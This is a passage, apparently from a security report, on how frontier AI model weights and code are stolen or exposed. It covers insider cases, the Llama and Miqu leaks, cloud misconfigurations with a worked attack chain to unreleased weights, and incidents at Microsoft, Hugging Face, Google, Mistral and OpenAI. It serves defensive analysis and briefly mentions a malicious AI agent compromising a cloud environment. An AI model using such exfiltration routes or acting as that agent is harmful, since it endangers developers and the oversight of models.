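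Li had recently sold xAI shares for about $7 million, so he had little obvious need to sell secrets. If the allegations are true, he fits the most common pattern in the report by Shaw and his co-author, in which someone takes material shortly before joining a competitor. A review of departing employees' activity in their last 30 days would have caught the upload.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. His job allowed him into the company's San Francisco offices, but prosecutors say in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he had no authority to enter a certain executive conference room or take part in its meetings. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in the room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged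 into a USB port on the back of a television. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

Staff found the recorder during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times that month. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. According to Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, investigators also say he left a bag in another room containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

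Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, dozens of them recorded at OpenAI during September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, they also accuse him of uploading some recordings to Dropbox and of using AI to make transcripts and sorting them by date. They say his phone contained photographs of a confidential partnership document. If the recordings do cover most of September, OpenAI failed to notice the recording for weeks, although it found this particular recorder within two days.

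His motive is in dispute. In October prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They cited messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, as The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports. They also said he had repeatedly used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to look for details of the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi AI company. His lawyers say the government has no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence, and they describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

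In November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets. At a hearing the following week, however, one of them said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since having such material doesn't prove theft, but they leave unclear what the government thinks it can prove. Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, he said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

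Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that his trial would begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said after the arrest that "at this time" it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, and a company with poor logs could truthfully say the same. Still, investigators have since searched his devices, and prosecutors' later allegations concern recordings and a photographed document, not weights.

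Whether this would be model theft depends on what the recorder picked up, since meetings in the room covered both research and business plans. A recording of engineers explaining a model's architecture or training is a model artifact because it would help someone rebuild the model, while a recording about a partnership is not. A hidden microphone can collect know-how without anyone choosing to reveal it, and restricting access to the weights would not prevent this.

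### The leaks of Llama and Miqu

Weights became public in the two cases that involved outside recipients. In February 2023 Meta announced Llama, four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, for non-commercial use. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent, a download in which people who receive a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server that the owner could ask someone to shut down. People copied the models even though the four together took up about 236 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

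Meta responded that some people had tried to get round its approval process, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It asked some websites to remove material connected with the leak, with little effect. Within days of the leak, a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published free software that could run the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

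Meta did not publicly name the person who leaked Llama. An approved researcher may have posted the files or passed them to someone who did, or an outsider may have obtained them by deceiving Meta. An approved researcher who broke the terms would be an insider in the same way a partner is, because Meta gave them access. Someone who got the files through a false application is harder to classify, but resembles a planted spy.

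The Miqu leak is better explained, though the only explanation comes from the model's owner. In late January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The weights had been rounded to at most about five bits each, so even the largest file was under 50 gigabytes. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a private model that Mistral offered through its API.

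A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer that had received early access. He also said that it was an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2, and that the leaked copy was watermarked. A watermark is a hidden mark that can show which customer received a copy, but Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used it to find the leaker. He left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral, rather than demanding that the site remove the files.

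Mensch had reason to play down the loss by calling the model old. Still, his description helps explain why RAND counted Llama as a leak of one of the most capable models of its time, but said this was only arguably true of Miqu.

Neither leak fits OWASP's example of a disgruntled employee. The person Mensch blamed worked for a customer, so Mistral had no employment records to check for a grievance, and "over-enthusiastic" suggests someone who liked the model too much to keep it private. The Llama leaker's motive is unknown, but Meta had offered the weights to people at many institutions, and any of them could have passed on a copy without holding a grudge. Both companies could control who received the files and on what terms, but they could not then supervise the recipients as an employer supervises its staff.

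### The cases compared

| Case | Access | What left, and how | How it came to light | Status in November 2026 | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Engineer on AI supercomputers | Over 1,000 files on chips and data-centre software, through a personal cloud account | Later uploads and his appearance as head of a start-up, according to prosecutors | Convicted of theft; espionage convictions overturned; appealing | No |
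| Li, xAI | Early engineer with access to the whole technology stack | Confidential data, uploaded to personal storage, according to xAI | Security logs, according to xAI | xAI reports a written admission; temporary order against him | None reported |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineer allowed in the building but not the room | Meeting recordings, some uploaded to Dropbox, according to prosecutors | Staff found the recorder | Pleaded not guilty; trial set for January 2027 | OpenAI reports no sign of it |
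| Llama, Meta | Probably an approved outside researcher | Four models, by torrent | The public link | Leak undisputed; leaker not named | Yes |
| Miqu, Mistral | Customer's employee, according to Mistral | Rounded copy of an older model, uploaded to a public website | Users recognised its answers | Mistral confirmed the leak | Yes |

The three employees' cases differ in how quickly the company noticed. According to prosecutors, Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. xAI says it discovered Li's upload within weeks. The published weights attracted attention almost at once because the leakers wanted other people to download them.

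### Whether an employee has stolen a frontier model's weights

None of these five prominent cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by an employee of its developer. (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.) The list is incomplete, so there could be a confirmed theft among cases not covered here.

Even a complete record of public cases with no such theft would not show that none had happened, because a theft becomes public only if someone detects and discloses it. The cases of Ding and Alfozan suggest that copying can continue for weeks or months before a company notices. The company did eventually notice in both cases, so they probably make detection look better than it is.

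A company that detects a theft has reasons to keep quiet. Disclosure might worry customers and investors, and show other thieves what worked. If the thief returns the files and signs an agreement, the company may prefer to end the matter there. But a company that wants the police to arrest someone, or a court to stop a rival from using its secrets, will find it hard to avoid publicity. Google, xAI and OpenAI all ended up in public proceedings.

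An absence of reported thefts is only weak evidence that the risk is low, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that ten companies have frontier models and that 300 people at each have had access to the weights for three years. That makes 10 × 300 × 3 = 9,000 person-years of access. By a statistical rule of thumb called the "rule of three", if an event has not occurred in N opportunities, its true rate is below 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. If every theft became public, a record of no thefts would therefore put the rate below 3/9,000, or one theft a year for every 3,000 people with access. For a company with 300 such people, that still allows up to a 10 per cent chance of a theft each year.

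If only one theft in ten becomes public, the limit is ten times higher, at one theft per 300 people each year, or about one a year at each company. Thefts are probably far less common than that, but an absence of public cases could not rule out that rate.

The same absence is much better evidence against thefts that end in publication. Llama and Miqu both attracted attention within days, and a published copy of a leading proprietary model would attract far more. An employee who kept stolen weights at home, or passed them to a government that ran them in secret, might leave nothing for outsiders to notice. An intelligence service that obtained a model through an employee would want to keep the theft hidden from the owner.

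Employees may also rarely steal weights because most insiders want something else. Ding was starting a company that would build systems for training models, so Google's data-centre designs were more useful to him than a finished model. An engineer who moves to a rival that already has a strong model has little use for the old employer's weights. The rival could not openly sell access to them, and the engineer's know-how would be more useful for building its next model. Weights are more useful to someone who wants to publish them, or to a state without a comparable model.

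## What counts as a misconfiguration and how it leads to a model repository

An outsider who wants a model's weights doesn't need an employee's help if one of the company's own settings lets him in. He may not even have to choose a company to target. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a study of publicly accessible language-model servers, points out that network scanners can find such a server as soon as it appears on the public internet.

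### What makes a setting a misconfiguration

A misconfiguration is a setting that grants more access than its owner intended. "Setting" is meant broadly here. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines *configuration settings* as hardware or software parameters that people can change and that affect security or function. Examples include a folder's permissions, the addresses a firewall lets through, and a token's expiry date.

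NIST's definition of *misconfiguration*, from the same glossary, is broader than the one used here. It covers any "incorrect or suboptimal" configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. That could include a server that keeps too few logs, which helps a thief escape notice but doesn't let anyone in. The narrower definition suits theft by outsiders better because it covers only the settings that give access to the files.

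A software vulnerability is a flaw in the program itself that lets an attacker make it do something its developers never intended, even when every setting is right. Everyone who runs the same version has the flaw until the developers release a fix and users install it. A misconfiguration is a mistake in one owner's settings, which the owner can often correct in minutes without waiting for the developers. These terms aren't settled, though, and NIST generally counts both as vulnerabilities and separates them only for one of its validation programmes.

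The non-profit organisation MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, no longer uses "configuration" as a label for them. MITRE's *Configuration* describes configuration as a stage at which a person or an automated process directs a product to behave insecurely. MITRE tells analysts to record the insecure behaviour itself, such as a failure of access control. This is sensible for describing faults, but it makes misconfigurations harder to count because many of them are recorded under other headings.

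A thief with a stolen credential can get into a correctly configured repository. If he tricks an engineer into revealing her password, the repository still applies the permissions its owner chose. A misconfiguration can make the loss worse, for example if the engineer's account has access to far more than her job requires, but correcting it would not have kept him out of her account.

Some generous permissions are deliberate. Suppose a company decides to let all 400 of its researchers download the weights because approvals slow them down. The permission matches the decision, so it is an unwise policy, not a misconfiguration. UNDRR's *Misconfiguration of Software and Hardware*, a description of the hazard from the United Nations' disaster-risk office, similarly distinguishes security rules in particular systems from the high-level policy that sets an organisation's approach. A program that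 compares settings with policy would report no fault here, so someone would have to challenge the policy itself.

### Five borderline cases

A bucket is a container for files in a cloud provider's storage. If an administrator means to open a bucket to the company's staff but opens it to everyone, the bucket is misconfigured. Companies also keep some buckets public on purpose, for example to distribute free models. If an engineer copies private weights into one of these, the file is in the wrong place, but the bucket is still configured as its owner intended. A search for public buckets would find both kinds, but closing the second kind would be the wrong fix because it is meant to be public.

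Some storage services let a user share files through a link that contains a token. If an engineer means to share one folder but the token gives access to the whole storage account, the token is misconfigured, even though she published the link deliberately. A reviewer may confirm that she meant to share the link without thinking to ask what else it opens. According to RAND, Microsoft accidentally revealed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 through a token that covered more than intended.

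Whether a model registry without a login is misconfigured depends on who can reach it over the network. If everyone who can connect is entitled to read the models, the owner may have decided that a login was unnecessary. If someone later connects the registry to the internet by mistake, the network is misconfigured, even though the registry's own settings haven't changed. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, has this problem because its API has no built-in authentication. *Ollama in the Wild* notes that the API also lets users create, copy and delete models. Ollama's developers bear some blame for an unsafe default, but the software works as they designed it, and only the owner can know who is able to reach the machine.

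A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person. When a customer creates a machine in the cloud, the provider may attach a ready-made service account with broad rights so that everything works immediately. If the customer didn't know about those rights, she can't have intended them, and it seems fair to call the result a misconfiguration. If she knew and kept them for convenience, it is an unwise policy, even though the settings are identical. *JAF* (2026), a paper about AI agents that assess cloud security, describes the related difficulty of distinguishing a setting that software needs from an avoidable mistake, which takes knowledge of both the software and the local context.

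An engineer who publishes code with a key in it has exposed a credential, but a setting has granted more access than its owner intended only if the code was supposed to be private. The owner has to cancel the key, because deleting it from the current version leaves it in the code's history. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle credentials, cites earlier research which found that many secrets in public code remained valid long after they were published.

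### Ways round the main security system

RAND lists misconfiguration and two other faults in its category of bypassing the main security system. In all three, the attacker avoids the main defences by taking a path that the security team wasn't thinking about.

RAND's "incorrect configuration or security policy implementation" includes rules that a company has written down but never put into effect. For example, a policy may require access to end when a project does, but nobody removes the permissions. As an example of a wrong setting, RAND cites nearly 23,000 databases that attackers breached and held to ransom in 2017 because a common misconfiguration had left them without password protection. It also reports that more than 11 per cent of over 20,000 American data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation, though this figure presumably includes errors other than misconfiguration,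 such as emails sent to the wrong person.

Extra copies are a problem because permissions usually belong to a storage location, so a copied file is subject to the permissions of its new location. Uber, for example, kept backups of user data in a less secure environment outside its main service, and attackers exploited them. If everyone forgets about a researcher's temporary copy, nobody will know to protect it.

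Most systems also have ways in for unusual occasions, such as when a user forgets her password, an urgent repair can't wait for approval, or an administrator has to open someone else's account. A company may require a physical security key at the main login but still run an older login that requires only a password. RAND thinks that finding such an entrance takes a patient, systematic search, but that using it should then be fairly easy. It notes that hundreds of organisations left the administration consoles of their computing clusters open to the internet with no password.

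RAND puts exposed credentials in a separate category, the compromise of existing credentials. A careless user may leave a password where others can read it, or a badly designed system may reveal it even if the user makes no mistake. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 sets of changes on GitHub, a widely used code-sharing site, contained an unprotected secret.

RAND was particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which an organisation keeps for emergencies, administration or legal compliance. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, certain people may be able to reach all the relevant encryption keys. Some of them work in departments, such as legal, that are less familiar with technology and easier to attack. This access may be deliberate, but it has the same effect as the bypasses above.

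These faults do most harm in combination. A misconfigured server may expose a credential, the credential may open a forgotten backup, and the backup may hold the weights. Suppose an attacker needs four faults in a project to reach the weights, and each fault occurs in one project in ten. If the faults were independent, one project in 10,000 would have all four. But companies set up new projects from templates. If the template contains one of the faults, every project has it, and one project in 1,000 will have all four, which is ten times as many.

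### A worked chain from one permission

At a hypothetical company, researchers work in notebooks, web pages where they write code and run it on a remote machine. The notebooks share a service account that needs to read only two folders of test data. The engineer who set up the account was in a hurry and gave it read access to everything in the research department's storage, meaning to narrow the permission later.

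A university partner helps the company test a small model and has a login to one notebook. That notebook can read the logs of old training runs through the service account. One log contains a still-valid credential that a training program used to save checkpoints to the model repository. The company gives all its training programs the same rights in the repository, so this credential can also read the files of an unreleased model.

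Anyone who obtains the partner's password can therefore reach the unreleased weights. Only the service account has a broader permission than its owner intended, but a different setting at any other step would also have prevented this access.

| Link | What it connects | Setting that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's login | The university and the notebook | Require a second proof of identity and an approved device |
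| Service account | The notebook and all research storage | Allow it to read only the two folders of test data |
| Old training log | Research storage and a working credential | Strip credentials from logs before saving them |
| Training credential | The log and the repository | Make it expire when the training run ends |
| Rights in the repository | The credential and the unreleased weights | Give each training program access only to its own model |

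Several of these settings implement controls from RAND's guide to securing the AI lifecycle, such as restricting access to weights by role and separating the systems that process weights from other systems.

Each team at the company sees only its own part. The partnerships team approved a login for one notebook, the storage team sees an authorised account reading files, and the repository team sees a final request that looks like a training program at work. The systems allow every request, so a review of failed logins and denied requests would find nothing. The fault shows up only if somebody traces what the notebook can reach through everything it connects to.

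### Why machine-learning environments are prone to these faults

In most software companies, developers work with made-up data, and the valuable data is in the live service, behind stricter controls. But training a model, as OWASP points out, requires real data during development, and the parameters are in the development environment too. A company that keeps its usual, looser controls on development will leave the weights less protected than its live service.

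Because GPUs are expensive, many teams run jobs on the same cluster, and it is convenient to let everyone read everyone else's results. Training also fills storage quickly, since 100 full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model take about 98 terabytes. An engineer who moves older checkpoints to cheaper storage has to set permissions again for files they probably think of as clutter.

People use notebooks for quick experiments and paste credentials into them to save time. The cloud services that run notebooks may also have permissive default settings. According to the security company Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025*, most organisations that used Amazon's or Google's notebook service had left a risky default in place on at least one notebook. Amazon's default was root access, which gives full control of the machine, and Google's was a service account with excessive rights.

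Model developers also work with outsiders, including universities, contractors who label data and firms that test models for safety. OWASP notes that developing models with outside parties gives attackers more targets. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) found that 53 per cent of organisations had external accounts that could take on highly risky permissions. In 14 per cent, trusted third parties could reach more than three-quarters of the organisation's cloud resources.

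The tools change fast, and their users vary in experience. RAND wrote in 2024 that the pace of machine-learning development had led to compromises in security, and that the core infrastructure was less secure than most software engineers were used to. *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb, 2025) catalogues 20 common misuses of machine-learning cloud services, based on earlier research, providers' documentation, 377 systems on GitHub and a survey of 50 practitioners. The study concerns software quality and maintenance as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about theft, but it is consistent with RAND's account of people building quickly on services they don't fully know.

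Cloud providers and their customers share responsibility for security. Broadly, the provider protects the service's buildings, machines and software, and the customer decides who may use what. *SkyEye* (2025), a paper on permissions in Amazon's cloud, says that this "shared responsibility model" puts the burden of secure configuration on customers. Its list of common causes of misconfigured permissions includes complicated chains of trust between systems and broad roles that stay in use for convenience. A customer who assumes that the provider has chosen safe settings may never check them.

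Providers also build new services on top of old ones. Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* compares this to Jenga, because each layer can inherit risky defaults from the one below. A researcher who opens a Google notebook may not know that it runs on a general-purpose computing service, let alone that the service has supplied an account with broad rights.

Sometimes the platform is misconfigured even though the customer has followed its guidance. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined AI applications on Hugging Face and two similar platforms. The official guidance is to store credentials in a special field on the platform so that they never appear in the code. Some applications that followed this guidance still seemed to reveal credentials, because they wrote them to logs that the platform had made readable by anyone. The developers could not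 have learned from their own code and settings that the logs were public.

### How common the faults are

Recent studies have counted very different things. *Exposure Report*, by the security company Wiz, covers the private AI companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, except the few with no GitHub presence. Tenable used data from organisations' cloud systems, presumably largely those of its own customers. The AI data in its 2026 report run to December 2025, according to Doyle's *Tenable warns AI adoption is outpacing governance as cloud exposure risks surge* (2026). *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compares the permissions that cloud applications hold with the ones they need. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) pools test results on more than 2.8 million applications, contributed by security firms and others.

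| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Leading private AI companies | 65% had leaked a verified secret on GitHub |
| Tenable, 2025 | Organisations using Amazon SageMaker | 91% had a notebook with root access on by default |
| Tenable, 2025 | Organisations using Google Vertex AI notebooks | 77% had one with the over-privileged default account |
| Tenable, 2026 | Organisations in the cloud | 18% had over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services could take on |
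| *Permissions on the Loose* | 789 cloud applications | 47.7% had permissions they did not need |
| OWASP | Tested applications | 3.00% had at least one of 16 misconfiguration weaknesses |
| Gu and colleagues | 972,546 public AI applications | 936 (0.1%) followed the guidance but were flagged for possible leaks through logs |

The high and low figures conflict less than they appear to, because Wiz and Tenable counted organisations with at least one fault, while OWASP counted individual applications. If each of n notebooks has an independent probability p of a fault, the probability that an organisation has at least one faulty notebook is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 3 per cent chance per notebook and 50 notebooks, the probability is 78 per cent. A large company can be careful nearly everywhere and still be among the majority with a fault, and an outsider needs only one fault that gives useful access.

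Some of these faults don't lead to a model. Root access to a notebook gives control of one machine, and whether that exposes the weights depends on what the machine can reach. *Permissions on the Loose* covers general cloud software, not AI, but its finding that 18.8 per cent of applications could unnecessarily raise their own privileges is worrying for any system. Tenable's *Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* (2025) reported that 14 per cent of organisations using Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on ready-made models, did not explicitly block public access to at least one bucket of training data, though such buckets aren't necessarily public.

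Counts of servers on the open internet need similar care. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 public-facing language-model services across 15 software frameworks. Many let strangers carry out critical operations without logging in, and the study lists model theft among the risks. But some owners presumably wanted a public service, and many of the models were probably free to download anyway. The total is good evidence that people often put such software online without protection, but it provides little evidence about companies with valuable models of their own.

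Wiz and Tenable both sell products that find the problems they report, so they have an interest in high numbers. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* warns that a vendor's count of leaked secrets depends on how its detector works and what it counts as a secret, and that detection doesn't show a credential was live or that anyone exploited it. Wiz calls the secrets it found "verified", which presumably means that it checked them and answers part of this objection. Wiz also searched more thoroughly than most attackers would, covering deleted copies, old versions and the personal projects of people connected with the companies, as well as the companies' own code. It found a leak at one company that had no public code of its own and just 14 members on GitHub.

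Of these counts, Wiz's comes closest to model theft. At one unnamed company, a token in a deleted copy of some code gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Wiz does not say whether anyone else had found the token. Almost half of the messages it sent to warn the companies about their leaks failed to reach them or got no reply.

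## Exposures and breaches at organisations that hold models

In June 2023 Wiz warned Microsoft that a public token gave access to far more of the company's storage than intended, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. By then the token had been public for almost three years. Outsiders have also been able to reach private models on Hugging Face and Google's cloud, and private code at Mistral and OpenAI. Many of them were researchers who reported what they found, but criminals got into Mistral's code.

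### Microsoft's storage token

Microsoft's AI researchers published some image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading them from the company's cloud storage. The link contained a token that covered the whole storage account and let anyone who had the link read, change or delete files. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the person who creates such a token can limit it to one file, make it read-only and choose when it expires.

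The account held 38 terabytes of other data, including backups of two employees' computers. Wiz found that the backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. It lists no private language model among the account's contents. An attacker could also have replaced the public models with files containing malicious code, which people who trusted Microsoft's page would have run.

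The token first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October someone extended it to 2051. Anyone who inspected the storage account would have thought it was private, because users create these tokens on their own computers and the cloud service keeps no list of them. A search for public buckets would therefore have missed the problem. According to Microsoft (2023), the company's own scan for published tokens had detected the link, but the system wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

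Microsoft says that the token exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The second claim is hard to check from outside, because Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups. Those passwords may no longer have worked, since Microsoft describes the two people as former employees. Microsoft does not say whether anyone besides Wiz used the token. By default, its cloud keeps usage figures for up to 93 days, and the token was public for 1,069 days. Unless someone had turned on fuller logging for that account, the records would have covered less than a tenth of that time.

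This was purely a misconfiguration, since Microsoft found no flaw in the storage software. Microsoft has since repaired the scanner and extended GitHub's checks on public code to cover tokens with excessive rights or very late expiry dates. It advises customers to make such links last an hour or less.

### Published tokens for Hugging Face

In November 2023, researchers at the security company Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens. Lanyado (2023) reports in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* that 1,681 of the tokens they found still worked. Together these gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google.

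Lanyado writes that the team was able to "steal" (his quotation marks) more than ten thousand private models, but he describes downloading only one, which belonged to Microsoft. He doesn't say what that model did, or how many of the ten thousand were language models. Anyone can create a private model on Hugging Face, so many were probably experiments or lightly altered copies of free models. The number is good evidence of how much access the tokens gave, but little evidence of what the models were worth.

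The download depended on a vulnerability in Hugging Face's platform as well as on the exposed credentials. Hugging Face had retired tokens that belonged to organisations rather than people, and its software library refused to log in with them, but its servers still accepted them for reading. An organisation that had read the announcement that these tokens were retired might reasonably have thought its old ones were harmless. The affected companies probably could not have discovered the vulnerability from their own settings.

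Many of the tokens could also change files. Lanyado counted 655 users whose tokens had this permission, including 77 with write access to organisations' accounts. To demonstrate this, the team created an empty test model in the account Meta uses to distribute Llama. A company that gives a program write access when the program only needs to read files risks sabotage as well as theft.

The team also found more than 2,500 datasets associated with the private models, and Lanyado proposed widening OWASP's "Model Theft" to cover datasets. Because a training dataset helps someone rebuild a model, the term "model artifact" can reasonably be read to include it already, though OWASP's entry did not make this explicit.

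Lanyado does not say how long the tokens had been public. Lasso warned the owners, and many, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled their tokens the same day. Hugging Face stopped its servers from accepting the retired kind of token. Lanyado urged Hugging Face to search continually for published tokens and cancel them, as GitHub does with some of its own. People kept publishing tokens, and Wiz later found one that gave access to about 1,000 private models.

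### Copying models from a Google project

A company can also lose a model through flaws in a platform, without anyone publishing a credential. *ModeLeak*, by the Unit 42 research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two vulnerabilities in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models.

Customers of Google's cloud group their files, models and services into projects. The first vulnerability let someone with permission to start a training job obtain the rights of the service account that ran it. That account could read all of the project's storage.

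The second vulnerability allowed malicious code in one model to use the platform's service account to copy every other model deployed in the project. Deploying a model runs whatever code comes with it. An engineer could therefore expose her company's private models by downloading a free model from a public website and deploying it alongside them, without doing anything that looked unusual.

Unit 42 demonstrated this in its own project, where it copied the ordinary machine-learning models it had deployed and the adapters of its language models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a large general model to a customer's task. Google had disabled the export button for these language models, so the copying bypassed a deliberate restriction. A thief would have the results of the customer's training, perhaps with traces of sensitive data in them, but not Google's underlying model,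 which the adapter needs in order to work.

Service accounts with excessive permissions contributed to both faults. Customers can usually restrict such permissions themselves, but here the models ran in a part of the platform that Google managed. "Vulnerability" seems the right word because customers depended on Google for a fix.

Google fixed both faults. The Hacker News (2024) reported the research that November. Unit 42 doesn't say how long the faults had existed, and it doesn't describe any real victim.

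The team has since found other problems on the same platform. In one study Unit 42 showed how a malicious AI agent might compromise a customer's whole cloud environment, and Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts. *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (The Hacker News, June 2026) described a flaw in the software kit customers use to upload models. By default the kit did not check who owned the storage it was sending files to, so, as Unit 42 explains, a private model could end up in the storage of an outsider who had no access to the customer's account. Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Google fixed it in a new version of the kit, but customers have to install that version themselves, and an old copy on a forgotten machine would still have the flaw.

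### Mistral's code for sale

Mistral, whose Miqu model leaked through a customer's employee in 2024, had a different kind of breach in May 2026. Criminals hid malicious code in TanStack, a widely used collection of free software components, and a worm (a program that spreads itself) carried the attack to hundreds of other projects. The code searched developers' machines for credentials.

Mistral published an advisory on 12 May. For about three hours that night, poisoned versions of the software kits that Mistral gives its customers were available for download. The JavaScript versions did not work because they referred to a missing file. The Python version would have collected credentials from customers' Linux machines. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) states that a developer's device was involved, with "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure".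 Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May.

Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports that a group calling itself TeamPCP offered Mistral's code for sale, claiming to have around 450 internal repositories totalling about five gigabytes. The group wanted $25,000 from a single buyer and threatened to publish everything within a week if nobody paid. It listed the names of some repositories, which suggested code for running and fine-tuning models, tools for finance and law, and a bid for work with the drug company Pfizer. The post included no files that a buyer could check.

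Mistral told reporters more than it had disclosed in its advisory. It confirmed that attackers had briefly got into a system for managing its code. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that Mistral told BleepingComputer, a security news site, that the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that its research environments were untouched. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* adds that, according to Mistral's spokesperson, the attackers had supplied an extract from one repository. It contained code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing.

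Mistral and the sellers agree that outsiders reached private code, but disagree about how much and how important it was. The extract fits Mistral's account, though one sample is weak evidence about 450 repositories. Some of the repository names fit it less well. "mistral-inference-internal", for example, sounds like the code that runs the company's models, but it might equally be an abandoned experiment. Mistral has given no number of its own.

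TeamPCP also claimed to have stolen roughly 4,000 internal repositories from GitHub. According to Sophos, a security company, GitHub found a figure of about 3,800 to be "directionally consistent" with its own investigation. That makes the group's claim of 450 repositories more believable, but does not show what was in them.

The size of the archive is better evidence of whether it included weights. If it contained nothing else, five gigabytes could hold a model with 2.5 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 10 billion rounded to four bits each. The 450 repositories average about 11 megabytes each. Even if the advertisement was entirely true, the sellers almost certainly did not have the weights of Mistral's largest models, though they could easily have had the code used to train them.

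The price is weaker evidence. A rival might well pay more than $25,000 for good training code, so the low price could mean the code was worth little. But the sellers also offered to delete the code if Mistral paid, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), so they may have chosen a sum small enough for a company to pay quickly to avoid trouble.

The same campaign reached OpenAI. CNews reports that attackers compromised the devices of two employees who had access to a limited set of internal code repositories, and took credentials. OpenAI said it knew of no further attack using the credentials. It replaced the affected security certificates, which required users to update its Mac applications.

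In mid-September 2026, someone using a newly created forum account offered to sell what they said was Mistral's full source code and claimed to have breached the company again. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, reports that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. According to TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026), the company had found no evidence for the claim but had not said whether the code on sale was genuine.

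The denial could be accurate even if the code was real, because the seller might have been reselling what TeamPCP took in May. At least four repository names appeared in both lists. TechRadar suggests checking the archive for files created after 12 May or credentials that still worked after Mistral's clean-up, either of which would support the claim of a second breach. Nobody had produced such a file, and the seller had posted only four times, so a resale or a fraud seems more likely.

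In the confirmed breach in May, the attackers went through a supplier and then probably used stolen credentials. Misconfiguration had no known part in it. The poisoned packages were available for a few hours, but Mistral did not say exactly how long the attackers could read its code.

### The way into OpenAI's code

Also in September 2026, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, had gained access to OpenAI's private code repository. Unnamed sources had told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets".

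The researchers started from OpenAI's public user forum and exploited two faults. The first was a vulnerability in a component of the forum's software. The component's developers had fixed it about a year earlier, but the forum software still used an unpatched version. The second was a misconfiguration in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets an employee use one login for many services. The same system managed access to the forum and to sensitive internal services, so breaking into the forum let the researchers take over an employee's account that could read internal code.

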